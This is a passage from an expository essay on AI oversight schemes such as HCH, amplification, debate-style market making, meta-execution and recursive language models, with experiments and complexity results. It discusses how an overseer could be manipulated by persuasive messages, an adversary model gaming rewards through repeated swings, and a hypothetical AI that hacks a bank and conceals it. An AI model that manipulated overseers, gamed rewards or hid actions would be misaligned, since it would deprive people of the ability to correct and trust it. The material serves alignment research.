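Programming-language theorists face the same equation whenever a function calls itself, and they usually choose the least fixed point. They add a value, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), which means "no answer". Hugh starts with ⊥ in every entry of the table. He fills in the questions he can answer without help, then those he can answer from the new entries, and so on. If he needs a reply and finds ⊥, he must leave his own answer as ⊥. Under this rule, an entry never changes once he has filled it in. If he continues without limit, he gets the least fixed point, and every other table that passes contains all the same answers and perhaps more.

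Every well-founded question receives its one answer. The relayed question and the reversing question stay blank, just as a computer running such a program would loop and return nothing. The universal answer never appears, because no one writes it down first. But when Hugh insists on a second opinion, he waits for a reply before writing anything, so every entry stays blank even though he knew all the right answers.

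The rule about ⊥ means that Hugh can't react to getting no answer, but he can read and act on an error message from a copy whose budget has run out. More generally, a countdown turns one question into many, one for each number of calls remaining. These are well-founded, because each depends only on versions with fewer calls left. If a copy with no calls left guesses "yes" to the reversing question, the answer is "no" with one call left, "yes" with two, and so on. Each version has exactly one answer, which depends on whether the countdown started from an even number. For the two multiplications, if the last copy guesses 1.7 million, everyone above him passes on 1.7 million, however long the countdown was.

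*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) fills the blanks with random answers instead. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. This one takes a program and a number p. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle must reply 1 if the program returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may reply 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities.

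Their example is a program that asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the oracle's reply. If it returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would have to reply 1 and the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would have to reply 0 and the program would always return 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, where the rules let the oracle toss a coin.

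The oracle may randomise when the probabilities are equal, so a vertical line now joins the two parts of the curve where it jumped from 1 to 0, and the diagonal crosses that line. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that allow a range of outputs at some points. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version because there are infinitely many programs. Most of their proof shows that a limit of permitted replies is itself permitted. If a program's probability is strictly above p in the limit, it is also above p in all sufficiently close cases. The oracle must reply 1 in each of those cases, so its reply in the limit is also 1.

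Reflective oracles don't settle which solution to use, though. A program that asks the oracle the same question and returns the reply unchanged can return 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Each probability is consistent with some reflective oracle.

The same ambiguity arises in game theory, which is what Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the oracles for. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who could predict the opponent perfectly would always win, but the opponent can predict too. With a reflective oracle, each player picks heads or tails with equal probability. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But a game in which two drivers must keep to the same side of the road has several equilibria, and there is a reflective oracle for each one, so the choice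 of oracle determines which side they drive on.

Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players for a finite set of n queries about programs that consult the oracle only about each other, and at most B times per run. Any equilibrium of the game provides the oracle's probabilities, so a standard method for finding equilibria can find an oracle. The general case is harder. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to give players consistent beliefs about each other, and to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions. They show that their strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that eventually approach the right values, but nobody running it can tell how close the latest estimate is.

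### Paying someone to change the answer

Another approach, proposed in Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), is to change the procedure so that wrong answers stop being stable. One model, M, predicts what H will eventually think about a question. An adversary then writes an argument intended to change the prediction as much as possible. M predicts again given that argument, the adversary writes another, and they continue until the predictions stop changing. H reads all the arguments and gives a final answer. Training rewards M for having predicted that answer at every step, and rewards the adversary for each change it causes. The developers then keep M and discard the adversary.

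The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose that a share pays one dollar if H ends up saying "yes", and that its price is p. A trader with b dollars knows an argument that would raise the true probability to p′. If she buys shares first and then publishes the argument, her expected profit is

$$b\,\frac{p'-p}{p}.$$

If the price is 0.50 and a trader with 10 dollars has an argument that raises the probability to 0.80, she makes 6 dollars. She can also profit from a fall by betting on "no". A price that no trader can profitably move should therefore already reflect every argument anyone could make.

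If Hugh is asked whether 91 is prime and would normally relay the question, imitation alone allows either answer. In the market, if M predicts that Hugh will say "yes", the adversary can earn a reward by writing "7 × 13 = 91". Hugh checks the multiplication and changes his answer to "no". No argument that survives checking would change it back, so "no" is the only stable answer.

For larger problems, the adversary can cite M's own predictions. Suppose Hugh can only add two numbers at a time and needs the total of a list of eight. He decides to accept an argument only if it gives M's totals for the two halves and adds them correctly. For a list of one number, he accepts only that number. M must then be right about single numbers, since the adversary could exploit any mistake, and therefore about pairs, then fours, then all eight. So there is only one equilibrium, but the proof works because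 Hugh insists on shorter lists. If he accepted any valid-looking algebra, the adversary could defend the false claim "12 − 7 = 4" by citing M's prediction that 4 + 7 is 12, and defend that by citing 12 − 7 = 4. We would then have to hope that some other argument always breaks the circle.

The adversary's incentives cause another difficulty. Hubinger requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each tries to do well only on the current step. An adversary that cared about its total reward could release evidence for one side and then for the other, and collect a reward for every swing. But even rewarding each step separately may not lead to the truth. Suppose Hugh must estimate the number of heads among 1,000 coins, half of them heads, and there is time to show him only ten. He counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary picks coins at random, each one moves his estimate by half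 a head in a direction that M couldn't predict. The adversary would get no reward if M could foresee its choices, so it does better by staying unpredictable, and the predictions may not settle.

The universal answer is even harder to remove. If an argument persuades Hugh and convinces him to ignore whatever comes next, no later argument can change the price, and the market settles on the wrong answer. Hubinger acknowledges there may be equilibria in which people find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes that questioning the adversary about its earlier arguments and inspecting its internal workings would expose them.

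Christiano's post had already defined a market version of HCH, in which traders predict what a human will say after consulting the same market. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which act as traders and update a shared probability as they add evidence or reasoning steps.

### Which solution does training find?

Distillation trains a model to imitate an overseer who is consulting that same model. The usual loss for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the overseer's answer. If a definite table passes Hugh's test, a model that reproduces it assigns probability 1 to his answer on every question, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible. The table of right answers and the universal answer both have zero loss, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

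The loss can't reach zero when answers are random. On the reversing question, a fair coin gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the lowest possible. A model that says "yes" 90 percent of the time, for example, makes Hugh say "no" 90 percent of the time, and its loss is 2.08. On the relayed question, a fair coin also gives a loss of 0.69, but any definite answer gives a loss of zero. This difference has no effect in ordinary training, which takes Hugh's answers as given and adjusts only the predictions. But if training also credits the model for how it influences Hugh, it will favour whatever makes him predictable, such as always repeating the universal answer, over honest answers whose wording varies from day to day. Hubinger notes that amplification needs myopia for this reason.

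A predictor may make self-fulfilling prophecies without knowing that it is predicting itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that it is enough for the predictor to believe that some predictor is always right, and to keep revising its forecast until the story seems plausible.

Since the loss doesn't decide, the result depends on where training starts and how it moves. Assume that in each round the new model reproduces the answers of the overseer and the old model exactly. Here are four rounds, with Hugh's multiplication from earlier alongside the reversing question:

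| Round | 3 × 5000 | 300 × 5019 | 351 × 5019 | Will the answer be "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | wrong | wrong | wrong | yes |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | yes |
| 3 | right | right | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | yes |

Hugh needs no help with 3 × 5000, so the model learns it in round 1. This lets him answer 300 × 5019 correctly in round 2, and the whole problem in round 3. In general, answers to questions of rank r are correct from round r + 1 onwards. The untrained model's answers don't affect the result, because the wrong ones disappear one level at a time.

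On the reversing question, the model switches its answer every round. Rafael Harth's comment under Christiano's post suggests defining the buildable version of HCH as the limit of infinitely many such rounds, but this question has no limit. The model would settle on a coin flip if each round moved its probability only a tenth of the way towards Hugh's, because its distance from 1/2 would then shrink by a fifth each time. On the relayed question, the model keeps whatever answer it began with.

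Training can also move away from a good solution, such as answering every question correctly, if the model gives even a tiny share of wrong answers that persuade readers. Suppose the untrained model gives the universal answer described earlier, which persuades three readers in four, once in a thousand replies. Its share grows by about half in each early round, reaches 5.5 percent after ten rounds and 54 percent after seventeen, and then approaches 8/9.

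### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether correct answers would really spread upwards in this way. They ran four processes at the same time:

1. The overseer H answered sample questions with the model X's help, and a program recorded every sub-question, reply and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learned to predict H's decisions from these records.
3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with X's help.
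4. X learned to predict the answers.

H′ is meant to save the overseer's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. It must also keep learning, because X's replies change as X improves.

X was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each question concerned a set of facts, such as the edges of a graph. H never saw the whole set, but could ask simple questions about it, which were the leaves of the tree, and receive correct replies immediately. Problem size started at 8 and increased towards 64 whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 percent of its training answers.

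| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k applications of a permutation? | Apply it k/2 times, then k/2 times more, with an extra step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition and look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to x's part of a graph? | Find a vertex nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
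| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the next vertex on the way, ask for its distance to y and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The direct method used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used none and needed H only thousands of times per task.

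The results for permutation powering follow the same order as the table of rounds. The combined system can square and cube without help from X, so it soon did both almost perfectly. Higher powers followed, up to those between 32 and 63. X was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. At each depth, the combined system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several replies from X to all be correct.

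The shortest-path task is the most interesting one here, because its questions aren't well-founded. To find the next vertex on the way from x to y, H begins by asking X for the next vertex on the way from x to y. It then gets another candidate, either by asking X the same thing again or by picking a random neighbour of x, with equal chances. If both candidates really are neighbours of x, H asks how far each one is from the destination and returns the closer. (The published rule measures the distance from the candidate z instead of from y, apparently by mistake.)

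The random neighbour rules out the bad solution. Suppose x has two neighbours, only one of them on a shortest path, and X already judges distances correctly. If H always asked X for both candidates and X always gave the wrong one, H would see the same wrong vertex twice and return it, so the error would last forever. With the random neighbour, H finds the better vertex a quarter of the time, and X starts to learn it. If X copies H exactly each round, its error rate falls from 100 percent to 75, 47, 23 and then 8 percent, and it can settle only at zero. X's distance judgements become reliable near y first and then farther out, because H can check directly whether two vertices are adjacent.

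Christiano later told cousin_it that somebody has to do the work of ruling out a bad solution, and the random neighbour is an example of that work. Trying a random neighbour helps because H can compare two candidates and has a source of suggestions other than X. For the tram question, random suggestions would rarely be good, and Hugh has no simple way to check whether one answer is better than another.

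Christiano and colleagues also made X's training target change more slowly. When H′ consulted X, it used an average of X's recent versions over about 1,000 batches of training data, which seemed to make early runs more stable. The training questions also mattered. X can help only with sub-questions like those it has practised, so the training set must include everything that H might ask on the way to an answer. The researchers could choose such a set from the start for these tasks, but the designer would have to construct one for real questions.

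Researchers have since trained models far larger than X on recursive work, but with a different aim. In 2018, X learned only the final answers, and the developers discarded the tree. Zhang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to split up problems itself, using selected runs of an RLM built on the much larger Qwen3-Coder. This improved its results on their long-input tasks. They also used reinforcement learning to train the even smaller Qwen3-4B to find two items in inputs of 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to finding eight items in a million tokens.

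## How can each consultation stay small when the problem is large?

An RLM can search a million tokens because no single call has to read them all. Other consultation schemes also need to limit how much each participant reads, because that amount tends to grow both as questions pass down the tree and as answers pass back up.

As questions pass down the tree, each consultation grows because it carries more history. Vaniver proposed preventing loops by sending each copy the whole list of earlier questions. In a tree of depth 9, a leaf would then receive ten questions, which is manageable. But a copy may also need to know what the people above him have already found out. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and passes on all the replies so far, a leaf can receive nine earlier exchanges from each of the nine people above him, or 81 in total. At 100 words each, these would take about half an hour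 to read, and he has only 15 minutes.

Answers accumulate as they move up the tree. In Ought's basic design, each caller has a workspace that keeps every sub-question and its reply in a list below the original question. Suppose each leaf replies with 50 words, and everyone else pastes together the ten replies they get. Replies then become ten times longer at each level, and in a tree with a billion leaves, the person at the top receives 50 billion words. Limiting each reply to 100 words would cut this to at most 1,000 words, however deep the tree is, but callers would have to leave things out. For some questions, such as sorting a list, they can't do that because the answer is as long as the input.

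Another reason for Ought to keep the workspace short is that each new worker has to read it from the start. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over after each sub-call, because a caller who waits for replies either uses up his 15 minutes or, if the clock stops, gets extra time to think. The new worker knows only what the workspace contains. Workers could overwrite old entries to save space, but later workers couldn't see what earlier workers had deleted.

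### Passing on a list without reading it

Pointers let H work with the million-element list, which H could not receive in plain text. In Ought's version, H puts square brackets around part of a message, and the recipient sees only a label such as #1 in its place. The recipient can open the label to see the hidden text, or pass it to someone else unopened.

Here is how Hugh and his copies might sort the list. Hugh receives the request "Sort #1" and opens the label:

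```
#1 = the list with first half #2 and second half #3
```

Hugh asks one copy to sort #2 and gets back #4, a pointer to the sorted half. Another copy sorts #3 and returns #5. Hugh then asks a third copy to merge #4 and #5. The third copy looks at the first number on each list, say 12 and 31, and takes the 12. She asks another copy to merge what remains, then replies with "the list with first element #6 and remaining elements #7". Each message is at most about a dozen words long, and nobody looks at more than two numbers.

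The number of consultations can still be large. The whole sort takes up to about 19 million comparisons. In the last merge, each copy waits for the next one to merge the remaining numbers, so the chain of waiting copies can be almost a million long.

In Christiano's meta-execution, every object is represented as a message, which is a short text with pointers to other messages or to agents. A large object is therefore a tree of messages, and an agent working on it sees only the nodes it has opened. Even a word can be a tree, with one message for its first letter and another for the rest. The program that runs the scheme reads the final answer the same way, requesting the first character and then the rest. If necessary, it can do this using only yes-or-no questions.

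No agent can alter a message. Someone who asks a copy to sort the list [purple] gets a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] still refers to the old one. A new list can take little extra storage, because its tree can reuse most of an old one. Changing one number in a million-element list stored as a balanced tree requires about 20 new messages. The rule also simplifies H's instructions, since Ought can tell H to return whatever is most helpful to the agent who asked. If H could change a list in place, he would also have to consider everyone else who held a pointer to it, most of whom he would never hear about.

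Recursion with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, but someone who passes on a pointer without opening it can't check what it refers to. If the list at #4 is out of order, Hugh won't notice when he sends it to be merged, and the final list will probably be wrong too.

### Asking the same copy again

In weak HCH, a copy answers one question and then disappears, while in strong HCH, Hugh can keep a pointer to the copy and continue the conversation. In Ought's version, he first gets a pointer, @1, to an agent who hasn't received any messages. When he sends @1 a question, he receives an answer and a second pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange.

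Suppose @1 tells Hugh that the tram line would cost 200 million. Hugh can ask @2, the version of the agent that remembers this exchange, whether the estimate includes the vehicles. @1 wouldn't understand the same question, because it refers to the agent as it was before the tram came up. Hugh can also give @2 to another copy who wants to question the estimate. His own messages stay short because the agent who made the estimate keeps the history.

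But somebody still has to read that history. Nobody can save and restore a real person's state, so Ought would have a different worker answer each follow-up, with the workspace as the only record of earlier exchanges. After a hundred follow-ups, the next worker would have a hundred exchanges to read.

A commenter raised a more basic objection about amplification. After enough rounds, the model that H consults is stronger than H. If one copy of the model can remember earlier messages, H has little reason to split the question, because he could give it to that copy and keep asking it to continue. A model would then be supervising its successor, with more time to think than the successor has, and H would have nothing to do. The commenter thought that this might still work, or that the designers could tell H not to use the model this way. But then they would be trading safety against ability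 each time they decided how much follow-up to allow.

In idealised HCH, the copy is no stronger than Hugh, so the objection is weaker. But a hundred follow-ups of 15 minutes each would give one copy 25 hours to think, and the scheme was meant to show what people could do with only a short time each.

### Keeping the prompt outside the model

RLMs apply the same idea to language models. The variable that holds the prompt works like a pointer, and printing part of the prompt is like opening the pointer.

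The top-level model's history still grows slowly, because each turn adds the model's code and a fixed-size description of the output. If each turn adds c tokens and the context window holds K, the model has at most K/c turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 136 turns, or slightly fewer counting the instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't regard this as a fundamental limit. Each turn can start any number of sub-calls, and a designer could also move the history into a variable.

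Code has to make the sub-calls, however, because a model that writes out each sub-question in 50 tokens would fill the same window after 5,440 of them. The 787 questions that Qwen3-Coder had to sort form 309,291 pairs, and a loop of a few lines could make a sub-call for every pair. An answer can also be longer than the window if the code builds it in a variable.

The usual alternative is compaction. When the context exceeds a certain length, a model summarises it and continues from the summary. The model has to choose what to keep before reading the rest, so it can drop details that matter later. Suppose page 3 of a planning inquiry mentions a surveyor by name, and page 900 shows that the surveyor's brother owned the land. A summary of the early pages has probably dropped the name, but an RLM can find it by searching the variable that holds the full text.

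Zhang and colleagues' results point in this direction but don't isolate the effect. With GPT-5, the compaction agent answered 70.5 percent of the questions about 1,000 documents, compared with 91.3 percent for the RLM. To save money, the researchers had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. On two of the other three tasks, the input fitted inside the window, so little compaction was needed and the agent scored about the same as GPT-5 alone.

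On those two tasks, the whole input fit in GPT-5's context, but the model still did badly. Zhang and colleagues found that its performance fell as inputs grew, well before they reached the context limit. A shorter context can therefore help even when the whole input would fit.

### Are small pieces safer to read?

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano also argues for keeping views small because an overseer who reads only simple messages may be harder to manipulate. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person who asked. It could be a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding copies of the same overseer doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one will persuade them all. But if the copies split every message into pieces too simple to contain an attack, none of them will read one.

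Elsewhere he gives the extreme example of an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If one copy reads each word, and the copies that work out the meaning of the sentence have only pointers to the words, perhaps no copy sees the whole phrase.

The argument needs a measure of complexity that falls when someone splits a question. Christiano imagines that he makes up a query at random, with no bad intentions, and writes μ(Q) for the probability that he produces the query Q. Its complexity is

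$$k(Q)=-\log\mu(Q),$$

so a complex query is one that he would be unlikely to think of. He assumes that half the time he begins with another random query and picks one of the sub-questions that come up while answering it. If every query has N sub-questions, and Q₁, Q₂, … are the queries that can lead to the sub-question Q′, then

$$\mu(Q')\ge\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i).$$

Q′ is therefore simpler than Q₁ whenever Q₁ contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum, which is 1/32 for N = 16. In other words, someone who sees only the sub-question must have little chance of guessing which question it came from. "When did [a] happen?" meets this condition because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu or almost any other event. If the message named the event instead of using a pointer, it could have come from far fewer questions.

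If every split passed the test, the consultation would also have to end. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/μ(Q) queries can be at least as likely as Q, and the complexity can't fall forever. Christiano doesn't claim every split would pass, and he expects someone to find a better definition.

Eventually the questions are too simple to split, and the overseer must be able to read them safely. Ten people working full time, each writing a query every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million queries a year. Christiano thinks people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the ten could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random queries. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where in between attacks would appear.

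Either number allows only very short messages. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word messages and 10²⁸ possible seven-word messages. Since some messages are much more likely than others, an overseer limited to the most common queries could read somewhat longer messages, but not a page of unfamiliar text.

Questions that are safe on their own may also be unsafe in combination. Suppose a copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question looks harmless, but together they produce a plan that pursues an imperfect description as far as possible and doesn't allow for the user wanting to correct it. Christiano suggests that the copy instead ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess.

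In a note added to a 2016 post on the subject, Christiano wrote that it was now clear that meta-execution couldn't provide this kind of security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### What the overseer knows but can't take apart

Some abilities work only on whole inputs, and Wei Dai gives translation as an example. A person who has learned French from thousands of sentences may translate well without being able to explain how, and can use this skill only by reading a whole sentence. If no copy is allowed to read a whole sentence, none of them can use the skill.

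Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to keep splitting tasks. This replaces the original human with what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion or so most common queries. After enough rounds, this overseer might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. We could even replace him with a table of his answers. Christiano hopes that enough lookups in such a table can still produce reasoning of any sophistication, and that the system can then learn French from outside sources. He leaves open whether this is true.

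Dai asked how the approach would work for a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The sentence may be about some of the undisciplined children or about undisciplined children in general. Christiano suggested dividing the sentence in two at every possible place, asking copies for the likely meanings of each part, and then asking how plausible each combination is. He admitted that he would have to go much deeper to find the second meaning, perhaps by searching a large database for similar phrases.

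He also noted that the whole tree would be exponentially slow. If the copies divide every part in every possible way down to single words, a 20-word sentence needs 3¹⁹ calls, or about 1.2 billion, before anyone judges plausibility. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so storing the answers would remove most of this work. Finding the right meaning is harder. A fluent reader might notice the ambiguity at once, or at least feel that a translation sounded wrong, but a copy who sees three words at a time can do neither.

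In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that the same thing could happen to the overseer's corrigibility, by which he means, roughly, being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. To do this, a person learns what the user is like, works out what a request probably means, and balances what the user asked for against what the user would want. Much of the knowledge this requires may be as hard to break into parts as knowledge of French. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realising it.

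Dai thinks learning these things from outside doesn't help, because the system faces the same choice again. If it consults other people in large pieces, it may manipulate them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but if it uses small pieces, it misses what they know. He therefore can't see how to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano replied that much of this concerned competence. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks a bank, because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano wouldn't call that incorrigible unless the AI hid the hacking because it expected the user to stop it. He thinks a small-view overseer could reliably avoid that kind of concealment, because the AI would have to do something actively wrong. For mistakes made from not knowing what the user would object to, he thinks the overseer would only need enough competence to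 avoid the worst ones.

Another commenter described this as a trade-off. Letting overseers see more may make them more competent but also more open to attack, and he wasn't sure that any amount would leave them both competent and safe enough. The discussion didn't settle the question.

### Ten minutes each

Ought tested how much people can do in short turns. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay, a web app in which people take turns changing a shared workspace, each with a strict time limit. They don't have to split the problem.

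Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report an experiment in *Solving math problems by relay*. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the code and a shared document of notes. The relay ended when someone found the answer, which the website could check.

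The players solved four of the 40 problems in 48 hours. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes, within that range, but the effort was uneven, and 15 problems had chains of five people or fewer. The players might have solved more problems with more turns, so the result probably makes the method look worse than it was.

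More turns didn't always help, though. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours in total on a single problem. They made substantial progress, but one line of code wrongly marked a number's first digit as unused, and the mistake was still there at the end. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand the program and find the error. On another problem, 13 attempts brought the answer to within 0.00000001 of the correct value, which didn't count as a solution.

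One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about primes required a fast way to test whether a number was prime, which he could write without understanding the rest. Other players began to label their notes so their successors would know what to skip, and some used their turns only to tidy up.

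Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems like these. They didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

Relay limited each player's time but not the length of the notes. The ten-page document is an example of the growing workspace described at the start of this section, so the results are better evidence of the need for small views than of how well they work. Ought later tested small views by having each participant judge one step of an argument about a movie review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even though the arguments had at most five steps.

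### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted the relay results. In a post he described as a deliberately one-sided rant, he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argued that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and want to help, but organisations still struggle because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work into parts that fit together. For example, a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contracts will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contracts. Companies have not solved this problem, even though they could make a great deal of money by doing so.

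The published account of the relay is more mixed than Wentworth thought. He had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn, and he thought the published account matched this. But on a problem called Prize Strings, for example, three players in a row built on each other's work and got the right answer.

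He accepts that some problems can be split, as factories do all the time. But he argues that a scheme for overseeing AI has to split nearly every problem it handles, including all the sub-problems, and that a single problem that is hard to split can ruin the result.

A commenter with experience of engineering teams described what goes wrong when each person sees only part of a problem. On his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappeared when somebody realised that the customer needed something else. Ten people could find such solutions because they constantly explained things to each other and came to understand much of each other's work. He expected a project to collapse if those ten were replaced by 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

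Dai, although sceptical of HCH, replied that economists usually explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests. Copies of one person would have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk, until they agreed that everyone would pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price worked because people could then see how much their choices would affect the others, which good intentions alone hadn't made clear.

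Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted the difficulties with relay before anyone played. He expected one Project Euler problem to take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. But he thought AI systems would differ from companies. Developers could work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee. The group could also be enormous, since 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate 2¹⁰⁰ agents.

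Wentworth rejected the argument from size because, in his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He accepted the argument about shared methods, but said that if so much depends on these methods, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people now. Relay was not such a test, because most of its players were new to the game and had to invent their methods as they played.

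## What can such a scheme compute under each limit?

Shah pointed out that 100 rounds of amplification could approximate 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, is one way to describe what so many agents could do. This kind of analysis ignores the difficulties that Wentworth described and assumes that everyone follows instructions perfectly.

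### Five classes of problems

Each problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of length n. A class contains every problem that some program can solve within a given limit.

| Class | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The number of steps is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ | Is this list in order? |
| PSPACE | The memory is at most a polynomial in n, with no limit on time | Can the first player force a win at Go within n moves? |
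| EXP | The number of steps is at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | Can the first player force a win on a board of any size, with no limit on moves? |
| NEXP | A program can check a proof of any "yes" in exponential time, but may need longer to find one | A short program describes an enormous map. Do three colours suffice to keep neighbours different? |
| R | Some program always stops with the right answer, however long it takes | All of the above, and much harder problems |

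Each class contains the ones above it. PSPACE is part of EXP because m bits of memory have only 2ᵐ possible contents. A program that returned to the same contents would repeat itself forever, so one that stops must do so within about 2ᵐ steps. Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P. They expect the same of PSPACE but haven't proved it. Some problems lie outside all five classes. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

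### Trusting an optimal model

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) asks which of these classes each oversight proposal can reach. In its model, H is a program that runs in polynomial time, so H can solve any problem in P but nothing harder. The trained model M can be as powerful as necessary. H may use M as an oracle, so each question to M counts as one step, however much computation the answer would take.

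A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which every model that is optimal in training answers every instance correctly. H only has to know that the model is optimal, and doesn't have to be able to check its answers.

In amplification, M is optimal when it has zero loss on every question, so its answers must form a table that passes Hugh's test. Hugh therefore needs a strategy that only one table can pass, and that table must contain the right answer.

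Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In his strategy, H imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a strip of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short table of rules that determines what the head does next. H receives a question that describes the machine's whole situation, including the contents of the strip, and works out one step. If that step finishes the computation, H returns the machine's answer. Otherwise, H asks M about the new situation and returns M's reply.

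Each copy of Hugh does a little work before passing the question on. No copy asks more than one sub-question, so the tree is a single chain as long as the machine's run. The questions stay short because a machine for a PSPACE problem uses only a polynomial amount of tape. For problems in EXP, the tape may grow exponentially long, too long for any copy of Hugh to read.

### One cell at a time

A commenter on the post sketched a way around this, in which Hugh asks only about one cell at one step and never describes the whole strip. Hubinger replied that he had already drafted a similar proof, which he published in July 2020.

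We can try it on a small machine with two working states, A and B, which starts in state A at cell 0 of a strip filled with 0s.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | answer "yes" |

The machine finishes after six steps:

| Step | State | Position of head | Cells −2 to 1 |
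|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | B | −1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | A | −2 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | B | −1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | yes | 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

Suppose someone asks Hugh for the state at step 6. He asks what the state was at step 5, where the head was, and what the cell under it contained. The replies are B, −1 and 1, so the last rule applies and he answers "yes". If someone asks for the position of the head at step 6, he asks the same three questions.

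If someone asks what a particular cell contains at a given step, Hugh first asks where the head was one step earlier. If the head was elsewhere, the cell hasn't changed, so he asks what the cell contained at that earlier step and returns the reply. If the head was at that cell, he also asks for the state and the symbol, then uses the rules to find what the machine wrote. He answers questions about step 0 directly.

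Every sub-question is about an earlier step, so the step number serves as a rank, and the only table that passes Hugh's test is the one that records what the machine actually did. The table's answers about step 0 are right, and if its answers about one step are right, so are its answers about the next, because Hugh only has to apply the machine's rules.

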